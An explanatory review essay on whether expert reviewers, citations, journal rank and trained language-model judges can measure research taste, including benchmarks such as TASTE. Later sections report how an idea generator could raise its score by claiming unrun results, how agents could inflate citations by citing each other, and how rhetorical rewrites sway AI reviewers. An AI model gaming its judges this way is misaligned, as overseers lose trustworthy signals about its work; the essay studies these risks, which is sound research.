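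Both results can be right. In the data used by Fang and colleagues, each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with 9.6 more citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would average about 96 more than one at the 15th, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. But citations to grants with similar scores had a standard deviation of about 600, because a few grants led to papers with thousands of citations. Scores like these could therefore help a good deal in choosing hundreds of an agent's proposals, but they would be almost no help in deciding between two good ones.

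### What records of accepted work leave out

Both analyses cover only funded grants, which makes reviewers look worse at forecasting than they are. Suppose scores and later citations both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.19 across all applications. Among the top 20% by score, the correlation would be about 0.09, which is roughly what Fang and colleagues found. It is lower because the scores span a narrower range, as they did among the accepted NeurIPS papers from 2014, and not because the reviewers are worse at forecasting in the smaller group.

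Even after correcting for this, the scores still aren't good forecasts. In the selection model, a correlation of 0.19 would give the best-scoring of 100 proposals an expected importance only 0.48 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge.

Funders also approve some grants that score worse than the usual cut-off. A government audit that Fang and colleagues cite found that these made up 13% of the project grants funded between 2003 and 2007. If staff chose them because they saw something the panel had missed, these grants are probably better than most proposals with such scores, and the data make the panel look less accurate than it was. But Fang and colleagues point out that such grants often start with smaller budgets, which would reduce their output and make the panel look more accurate.

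Adding the rejected applications creates a different problem. A project without money usually produces less whatever its merits, so the panel's forecast partly fulfils itself. Overseers of research agents will have both problems if they record outcomes only for the proposals they approved. They could learn more by letting agents carry out a small random sample of the rejected ones.

Judgments can also attract attention to a paper after it appears. Tunger and Schaer (2025), in *On the Alignment of Post-Publication Reviews & Bibliometric and Altmetric Impact*, studied comments that experts had written for journalists about 521 new papers. A language model turned the comments into scores. Citations showed no clear trend, with 288 per paper in the lowest-scoring group and 298 in the highest, although the lowest group contained only 11 papers with citation data. News mentions rose with the scores,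 from about 100 per paper to 193. But the comments were meant to help journalists decide what to cover, so the experts may have caused the attention they seemed to predict.

### Novel work and late recognition

Reviewers might share a bias against unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for this by running a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigning evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the result for novel proposals can't be due to harsher evaluators getting more of them.

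Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found the opposite at 49 journals in biology and physics. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of submissions 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The journals also favoured papers that were otherwise conventional.

These studies may conflict less than they appear to. Evaluators can see evidence in a finished paper that an unusual idea worked, but they have to predict whether a proposed one will. Authors may also send leading journals only their most convincing novel work. Steering a research agent is more like judging proposals, so the finding by Boudreau and colleagues is probably more relevant.

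Early citations can also undervalue novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) searched research articles from 2001 for those whose references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A model trained on early citations or journal rank could therefore learn to underrate work that turns out to matter.

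Some papers wait much longer to be widely cited. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured this delay with a "beauty coefficient". It adds up how far a paper's yearly citations fall below a straight line from its first-year count to its peak-year count, giving more weight to years with few citations. Across 22 million papers, they found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and many sleeping beauties became important in a different field from their own. For example, a 1958 method for making graphite oxide became widely used about half a century later, when researchers needed it to make graphene. Even a reviewer with good taste couldn't have forecast that in 1958, so some of the gap between judgment and influence comes from unforeseeable later events.

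### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the training signal. They defined a paper's impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive, and taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high impact. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same subfield and a similar date. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs came from physics.

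The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. It attempts each pair eight times. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that scored above its own average.

Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on pairs it had not seen. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

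| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same fields and period as the training pairs | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology, a field absent from training | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference papers, ranked by review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

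The judge's training clearly carries over to later papers, and partly to other fields, but the test pairs were easier than most real choices. In the main test, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more. For the conference papers, Tong and colleagues left out those on which reviewers disagreed most, then compared papers from the top 10% by score with papers from the bottom 10%. The 88.5% is therefore not comparable with the 61% rate at which two sets of human reviewers ranked a pair of papers in the same order. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, also got 81.6% on the main test, so strong models already had much of the skill.

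### Using the judge to train an idea generator

The next step was to use the judge to train another model to generate ideas. This generator reads the title and abstract of a recent highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like those with high rewards.

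Three other language models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training, and voted on which would get more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when it started from papers published after its training period. On real pairs of papers, the same three models' vote had picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time.

That accuracy doesn't guarantee that the panel can judge invented papers. The generator has to present its idea as the abstract of a finished study. One abstract from before the training reports success on logic and coding tasks, although nobody had run the experiments. A generator could raise its score by claiming better results, which judges who see only the abstract can't check. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

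Their comparison also suggests that citations contributed only part of the gain. When they used a judge without any citation training, the generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time, so about three quarters of the improvement over an even split came without the citation record. The generator may have learned to write better ideas, or it may have learned what language models tend to like in an abstract. Because three other language models voted on the winners, the results can't distinguish these explanations.

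### Training a judge on journal rank

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) criticise citations as a training signal because citations take years to accumulate, depend on prestige and networks, and aren't available to editors deciding what to publish. The researchers instead used editors' decisions, training models to predict how good a journal each article had appeared in.

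The researchers worked with experts to sort the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They then reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. They trained models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field and had them predict the tier of new ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while two leading general models averaged 31% and 34%.

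In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members did the same task with 120 pitches. Individually they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6%. The majority vote of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time, and the best of the trained models scored 59.2%.

This is a striking result, but the contest was uneven. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, so the majority was often two people, and 31 of the 120 pitches tied and didn't count. The model had also been trained on 4,479 labelled examples. The experts' agreement on the exact tier was little better than chance (kappa 0.05), but they agreed more on the order of the pitches (Krippendorff's alpha 0.31). They seem to have shared some sense of which ideas were better but drawn the lines between tiers in different places.

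The general models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time without special training and 84.3% with it. GPT-5.2, also without special training, was right 78.7% of the time. So much of what training added on the four-tier task was knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers, which matters less to someone who only needs to rank an agent's proposals. It would be useful to know how the experts would have done on pairs.

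The models may also have learned which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would not score so close to chance. But an untrained model has not been shown which cues go with which tier, and thousands of labelled examples could teach it. Testing on journals that were absent from training would be a better check. When the researchers shortened the pitches, a trained version of GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests the smaller one relied heavily on wording.

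A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It labelled about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, because the top journals had since become harder to get into. It also had fewer training examples, which may explain some of the gap. Models trained on management did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32% and 38%. Tong and colleagues found better transfer between fields, perhaps because comparing two papers does not require knowing each field's standards.

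Gong and colleagues also warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work. They cite Boudreau and Teplitskiy for this, but the journals Teplitskiy and colleagues studied accepted novel papers more often.

### From predicting the record to having taste

A model that predicts citations shows taste only if citations track importance. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations and journal decisions reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of journals and network effects more than the quality of research. A model could predict citations well by learning to recognise the work of famous groups.

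Tong and colleagues answer part of this well. The judge never sees authors' names or institutions, and the two papers in each training pair match in subfield and date. They also tested the judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subfield, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge has learned more than which laboratories and broad subjects are popular.

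These controls show that the judge predicts citations for better reasons than one might fear, but they can't rule out fashion within a topic. One of a professor's papers may get more citations than another because it offers a convenient tool or appeared just as a method became popular. More fundamentally, the controls don't show that more citations mean more importance, so even a judge that forecast citations perfectly could misjudge importance.

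The short time span makes this worse. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The definition of impact covers all future years, but the test measures early popularity. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers are at a disadvantage on that measure. Tong and colleagues accept that their method can miss papers whose influence comes late.

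Early popularity is also harder to predict among similar papers. TastyBench, a December 2025 benchmark unrelated to Anthropic's TASTE, uses 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Its developers measured how quickly each paper gained citations over its first 15 months and asked models to compare the papers' core ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when the prompt encouraged them to think about what gets cited. Gemini did better when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, though these sections often discuss the findings. The models are now old, the sample is small, and there was no human comparison. Still, the contrast with Tong and colleagues' results would make sense if broad differences between papers are fairly easy to judge but differences among good papers on one topic are not.

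Trehan and Chopra avoid relying on citations by asking which of two directions a project should pursue next, the one its authors recommended or one from a similar paper. Eight models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs. In a pilot with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61% of choices matched the authors'. But authors' plans are also a doubtful standard, so Trehan and Chopra don't treat them as correct answers. Choosing the direction whose wording was closer to the project's description would have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

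Citations would be an especially weak target for agents that publish. Human authors can already raise their counts by citing themselves or trading citations with friends, and an agent could write dozens of papers that cite each other. Citation counts could also become distorted without any intent to cheat if many agents chose topics with the help of the same judge. Their papers would cluster on the topics that judge rates highly and cite each other, and a new judge trained on those citations would learn the same preference more strongly.

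Journal rank is harder to inflate, since an editor has to accept each paper. But Gong and colleagues suggest using their models for triage, so that confident predictions speed up decisions and people concentrate on the uncertain cases. This would save a lot of work, since the models were about 95% accurate on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. But the models' predictions would also influence the next round of publication decisions, and later models would be trained on those decisions as if they were the field's own judgment.

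### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations and journal ranks combine the choices of many people, so they hide the differences in taste that make up much of the disagreement between reviewers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to model those differences in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and gives each researcher their own weights. Suppose two proposals differ only in that the first is a point more novel and the second is a point more general. A researcher who weights novelty at 2 and generality at 1 will prefer the first by a point, while someone with the opposite weights will prefer the second. Extra rules cover preferences that depend on context.

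The system starts from weights for researchers in general, which it learns partly from hindsight. During training, a teacher model uses what happened after a proposal, such as later results and citations, to correct the written scoring guide and rules. A separate check rejects any correction that reveals the outcome. When the system judges a new proposal, it uses only information available at the time.

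Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the system and another 10 to test it. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the general weights scored 0.680 and the personal weights 0.693. With only 70 test comparisons, that difference amounts to about one comparison. The researchers sometimes made opposite choices about the same pairs, so their tastes differ, but 15 training comparisons each were too few to show a clear benefit from modelling those differences.

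Fan and colleagues also tried the citation-trained judge from Tong and colleagues as a starting point. After the same personal training, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge and 0.667 for one that scores proposals against a written guide. Because the target was researchers' own choices rather than citations, the result gives some support to the idea that citations contain information about taste. However, there were so few comparisons that the ranking of the judges could easily change.

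Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected much more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 machine-written ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The reward models trained on the researchers' ratings ranked pairs of ideas as their own researcher did 77% and 80% of the time, and as the other researcher did 75% of the time. Those trained on the language models' ratings agreed with the other language models 76% to 91% of the time, but with the two researchers only 46% to 67% of the time.

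The method may explain some of that gap, since the language models scored separate qualities with a guide while the people gave an overall rating. Two researchers are also a very small sample. But the result adds to the evidence that language models share a taste that people don't. This is a reason to doubt evaluations like the one by Tong and colleagues, in which language models judged ideas that a language model had learned to write for another language model.

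Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each rater. The two PhD researchers preferred their generators' ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 8% of the time. The training also penalised ideas for inventing gaps in the literature, repackaging old work or presenting expected results as real ones. For a generator trained to match a language model's taste, Gu and colleagues tested removing either these quality checks or the taste reward. The language model preferred the full version in 69 of 76 comparisons when the checks were removed, but in only 51 when the taste reward was removed. A learned model of a rater's taste was therefore a poor guide on its own, even by that rater's standards.

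## Trials in which experts judge machine-written research proposals

Citation counts and journal ranks mostly describe research that people chose to do, but someone steering a research agent has to judge machine-written proposals that nobody has carried out. Baig, Joren and Benton collected expert judgments of such proposals in AI safety between March and June 2026 to build the Anthropic benchmark TASTE, described in their paper *TASTE*.

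### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, such as why defences that score well in tests still fail against new attacks. For each question it wrote 80 short proposals and narrowed them to three, partly by favouring those most similar to the human-written ones. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals.

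Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical machine idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed each set in pairs for about 12 minutes and revised their scores. Only 14% of the overall scores were 4 or 5.

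To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This avoids the problem seen on the NIH panels, where discussion raised agreement only within each panel. The table shows how often the researchers preferred the same proposal for a given question. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
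|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' agreement was barely above chance at first, and discussion did not raise it overall. It rose only for strongly confident preferences, from 59% to 68%, and that increase could easily be luck because each figure comes from about 60 or 70 comparisons. One researcher supplied about half of the strongly confident comparisons after discussion. Averaging two discussion partners' initial scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that talking added information. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to be sure.

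If the 68% figure holds up, overseers could ask experts to judge only when they are confident. This would yield far fewer judgments, because researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of their 353 preferences after discussion.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 6% of disagreements came from confusing text, 5% from uncertainty about how well proposals answered the question, and 9% from not knowing relevant earlier work. More reading time, clearer writing and a literature search could therefore prevent up to 37% of the disagreements. These shares are approximate because a model assigned the categories.

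Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Experiments might resolve these disagreements, but careful reading won't. In a further 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment can settle how much novelty should count. The remaining 19% had other causes.

In one discussion, a researcher defended a plan to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step that others could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons by the end, but their rankings barely changed. An agent trained on either researcher's scores would learn to weigh novelty against groundwork as that researcher does.

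### What 77% measures

The benchmark leaves out most of this disagreement. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which produced many more pairs, and used each proposal at most ten times. This left 92 pairs. Researchers from the other discussion pair preferred the same proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy.

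"Accuracy" here means agreement with one researcher's preference, since nobody carried out the proposals. It covers only cases where that researcher was confident and saw a large difference, which were 19 of the 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. Agreement across all 353 was 49%, which is a better guide to ordinary judgment.

Counting only pairs with a large score gap can raise agreement even if the judges are no better. For example, two judges who put 61% of random pairs in the same order, as conference reviewers did, would agree on about 76% of the pairs that the first judge scored two standard deviations apart. In TASTE, however, when researchers were only weakly confident after discussion, agreement about proposals for different questions was 48% even with a gap of at least two points.

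The 77% is also a rough estimate. It is based on 85 of the 92 pairs, because the other seven produced ties. Choosing different pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit could have given a figure from 70% to 82%, and leaving out the four proposals that appear most often lowers it to about 70%. A single researcher's preferences decide the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, because nobody can measure a model's progress against labels that are close to random. But overseers choosing among an agent's better proposals will mostly face the close comparisons that the filter removes.

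### What models reward and what researchers reward

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, and the lowest score was 41%. Only Fable 5 scored above the range that guessing would normally produce, and with 19 models in the test, one of them could do so by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, which makes luck less likely.

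Giving models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings raised some scores, and Kimi K3 reached 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five models' average accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

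Baig and colleagues also asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more important and, separately, which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated with their own judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with those judgments (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers' preferences correlated more with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' own preferences had almost no consistent relationship with novelty. This fits earlier work, cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which found that machine-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

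The models may be bad at recognising importance. Or the researchers' overall scores may reward novelty more than importance, in which case a model could lose marks for correctly prioritising importance. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the researchers' preferences as correct.

Baig and colleagues also chose two of 40 machine-written proposals in December 2025 and submitted them to Anthropic's fellowship programme without saying that a model had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that they were machine-written. In a separate comparison, machine-written proposals beat paraphrased human ones about half the time. That result is uninformative because the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time.

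### Scores before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. The 79 reviewers rated the machine ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were similar, at 4.85 for the machine ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

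The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The machine ideas were the top picks from 4,000 generated per topic, although only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

Here too, reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for full papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility, so reviewers seem to have given little weight to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

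In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a human or machine idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten.

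| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas this difference could be due to chance.

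Luck in the first round of scoring may explain up to half a point of the 1.9-point drop. The 24 machine ideas that researchers carried out had first averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all machine ideas in the 2024 study. New reviewers would not be expected to repeat scores that were high by chance.

The reviewers' comments suggest a further reason. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. Reviewers had liked one machine idea because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped promised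 human studies from six machine ideas in this way, though excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

The correlation between the two rounds of scores matters more than the averages to someone choosing between individual proposals. The correlation for overall scores was −0.09 among machine ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. The correlation for excitement scores among machine ideas was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting in the first round tended to be rated less exciting in the second.

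Noisy scores would keep these correlations low even if reviewers could forecast perfectly. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.26, as at NeurIPS, the average score from three reviewers before and the average from four after would then have a correlation of only about 0.55. The observed correlation in overall scores, for human and machine ideas combined, is about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33. So the reviewers were far from perfect forecasters, but the data are consistent with moderate skill.

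The later scores don't measure importance alone either. Reviewers will probably mark down an experiment on an important question if the proposed method fails. The follow-up mostly shows that experts struggle to predict which prompting methods will work, which is a serious problem if an agent's training depends only on scores for proposals.

### Proposals that depart from what researchers did next

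Another way to judge proposals is to compare them with what researchers chose to do next. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Agents based on six language models used it to write more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers published between January and August 2026.

Citation matching measures how much the reference lists overlap. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share 5, the overlap is 5 of 35 different works, or 14%. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then combined the two averages. For idea matching, a language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another model checked which of these each paper shared with the most similar proposals,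 and rarer matches counted more.

The researchers also compared the 2026 papers with each other to establish a human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low, since the papers matched only about 12% of each other's ideas by this measure. People writing in 2026 could also respond to new work that the agents couldn't read. Most tests compared 300 proposals with 1,136 to 5,188 papers, but the agents stayed well below the human level even when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

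Agents often chose the same problems as researchers but different solutions. For example, some large models run with only some of their parts in fast memory, and loading the others takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained such a model to reuse recently loaded parts. One agent instead proposed predicting which parts the model would need next and loading them early. That looks like a reasonable alternative, and its difference from the paper is not evidence that it is worse.

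Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal's close match to a paper does not by itself mean better research, so they asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was widest for expected success (71 for papers, 50 for proposals) and narrowest for presentation (63 and 58). Proposals that matched a paper scored 54 for expected success, while those that matched none scored 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than opportunities researchers had overlooked.

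Two problems weaken the comparison between the proposals and the papers. Reviewers labelled the proposals as machine-written in 86% of reviews, so the review was hardly blind, although they also gave the papers that label in 39%. The abstract of a finished paper also usually reports results, which makes success look more likely.

Comparing matched with unmatched proposals largely avoids both problems and provides the best evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same, at 39 and 38, so the case depends on reviewers' expectations about feasibility and success. Si and colleagues found that the correlation between expected and measured effectiveness was only 0.17 for machine ideas and 0.02 for human ones. Reviewers may also doubt an approach because their field doesn't use it, in which case their doubts would reflect a difference in taste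 rather than poor taste in the proposal.

The results for individual models are another reason for doubt. The table shows idea matching, averaged over the four areas, when agents could read each other's earlier proposals. The ratings come from the expert review, which covered 16 proposals per model.

| Source | Idea matching | Overall rating by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
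| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Models whose proposals matched researchers' ideas more closely generally got lower ratings. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, had the most matches and by far the worst reviews. Its proposals may have been vague enough to resemble many papers, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this. The comparison covers only six models and the pattern could have several explanations, but it suggests that rewarding an agent for resembling its field would not reliably improve its proposals, even as judged by reviewers from that field.

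### Which mathematics problems people find interesting

Machine checking is most advanced in mathematics, but similar trials there have used competition problems rather than research proposals. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 online participants with college mathematics experience to rate problems for interest from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the participants, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did.

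The models were worse at reproducing the disagreement between people. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far each rating would have to move, on average, to turn one group's set of ratings into another's. The distance was 9.5 points between halves of the human group and 12.4 to 21.9 points between people and individual models. Combining four different models reduced the distance from the human ratings to 9.1 points. A single model might therefore approximate a panel's average opinion, but its ratings would miss much of the disagreement that matters on the community view.

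Models' ratings of how interesting a problem was also closely tracked their ratings of its difficulty. The squared correlation between the two averaged 0.47 for individual people, but was about 0.9 or higher for reasoning models. An agent rewarded by such a model could drift towards problems that are hard but not interesting. People and models also differed in their reasons for finding a problem interesting. When 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much factors such as an elegant statement mattered to them, their answers covered the whole scale, while most models kept giving the same one or two answers.

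Agreement was much weaker for problems that language models had written. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34 (0.11 when squared). Part of the drop may come from the choice of problems. The original set included "What is 28 + 13?", which almost any judge would rank near the bottom, whereas the machine-written problems were all meant to be interesting. The participants were also not research mathematicians, and the models are now old. Even so, a model that predicts people's interest in human-written problems needs a separate test on machine-written ones before anyone uses it to choose an agent's work.

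## Experiments on raising a judge's score without improving the research

No model in the expert trials had trained on its reviewers' scores, so it remains unclear how reliably those reviewers would judge work from a model trained to raise them. Experimenters can study this by keeping the research fixed, or by using tasks with known answers, and changing something else, such as the writing, the model's training or the judge's opinions. If the score rises but the work is no better, the judge is responding to something other than its quality. Some of these experiments used human judges, while others used language models or automatic scoring, whose weaknesses may differ from people's.

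### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a paper's style affects the scores AI reviewers give it. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR, 20 from each of six levels of human rating, and had two language models rewrite them. Each rewrite had to keep the methods, results and supported conclusions while changing one of six aspects of style. Each aspect had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a more assertive or a more cautious account of what was new. Five language models then scored the originals and the rewrites out of ten, without knowing which were which.

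Scores depended most on how a paper emphasised its evidence and presented its novelty. Between favourable and unfavourable versions of the same paper, the average difference was about 0.6 points for evidence and 0.5 for novelty. How broadly a paper framed its claims made a difference of about 0.4, while the other three aspects, including technical formality and sophisticated vocabulary, each made a difference of less than 0.15. The share of reviews giving an acceptable score (6 or higher) was 13 percentage points higher when the evidence was treated favourably than when it was treated unfavourably. For novelty and breadth, most of the difference came from lower scores for the cautious versions. An agent trained on such reviewers' scores would learn to avoid careful wording, even where the evidence called for it.

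The reviewers also gave separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. The framing of evidence and novelty affected soundness and contribution more than presentation, even though one would expect a change of style to affect presentation most. Contribution is the closest of the three to importance, so this is fairly direct evidence that style can change a model's judgment of importance. Some of the change in scores may be reasonable, though. Automatic checks confirmed that the rewrites kept the same citations, formulas and code, but not that every sentence kept its meaning. A version that plays down a comparison with earlier methods may leave a reviewer with less information for judging the work.

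Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, telling the reviewers to give concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. The average score fell by 1.36 points, but the papers stayed in much the same order, and the reviewers' sensitivity to style did not change consistently. The instructions had mainly lowered the overall level of the scores, and an error in that level is the easiest kind to correct.

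More elaborate rewriting raised scores surprisingly little. Combining all six favourable changes added only 0.2 points on average, nearly all of it from one of the two rewriting models. Repeating the process brought diminishing gains, and feedback from an AI reviewer helped no more than a second rewrite without it. These results are only partly reassuring, because nobody had trained the rewriting models on the reviewers' scores. A model that learned from thousands of attempts might find much more effective changes.

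### What sways human reviewers

Evidence about promotional writing and human reviewers is mostly correlational. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder that accepted 16.8% of them. A typical proposal had about one promotional word per hundred, counted from a list of 139 that researchers use to promote their work. After adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants and other factors, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, which for a typical proposal means a chance of about 20% rather than 15%. The pattern was similar in 3,210 applications from one university to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation.

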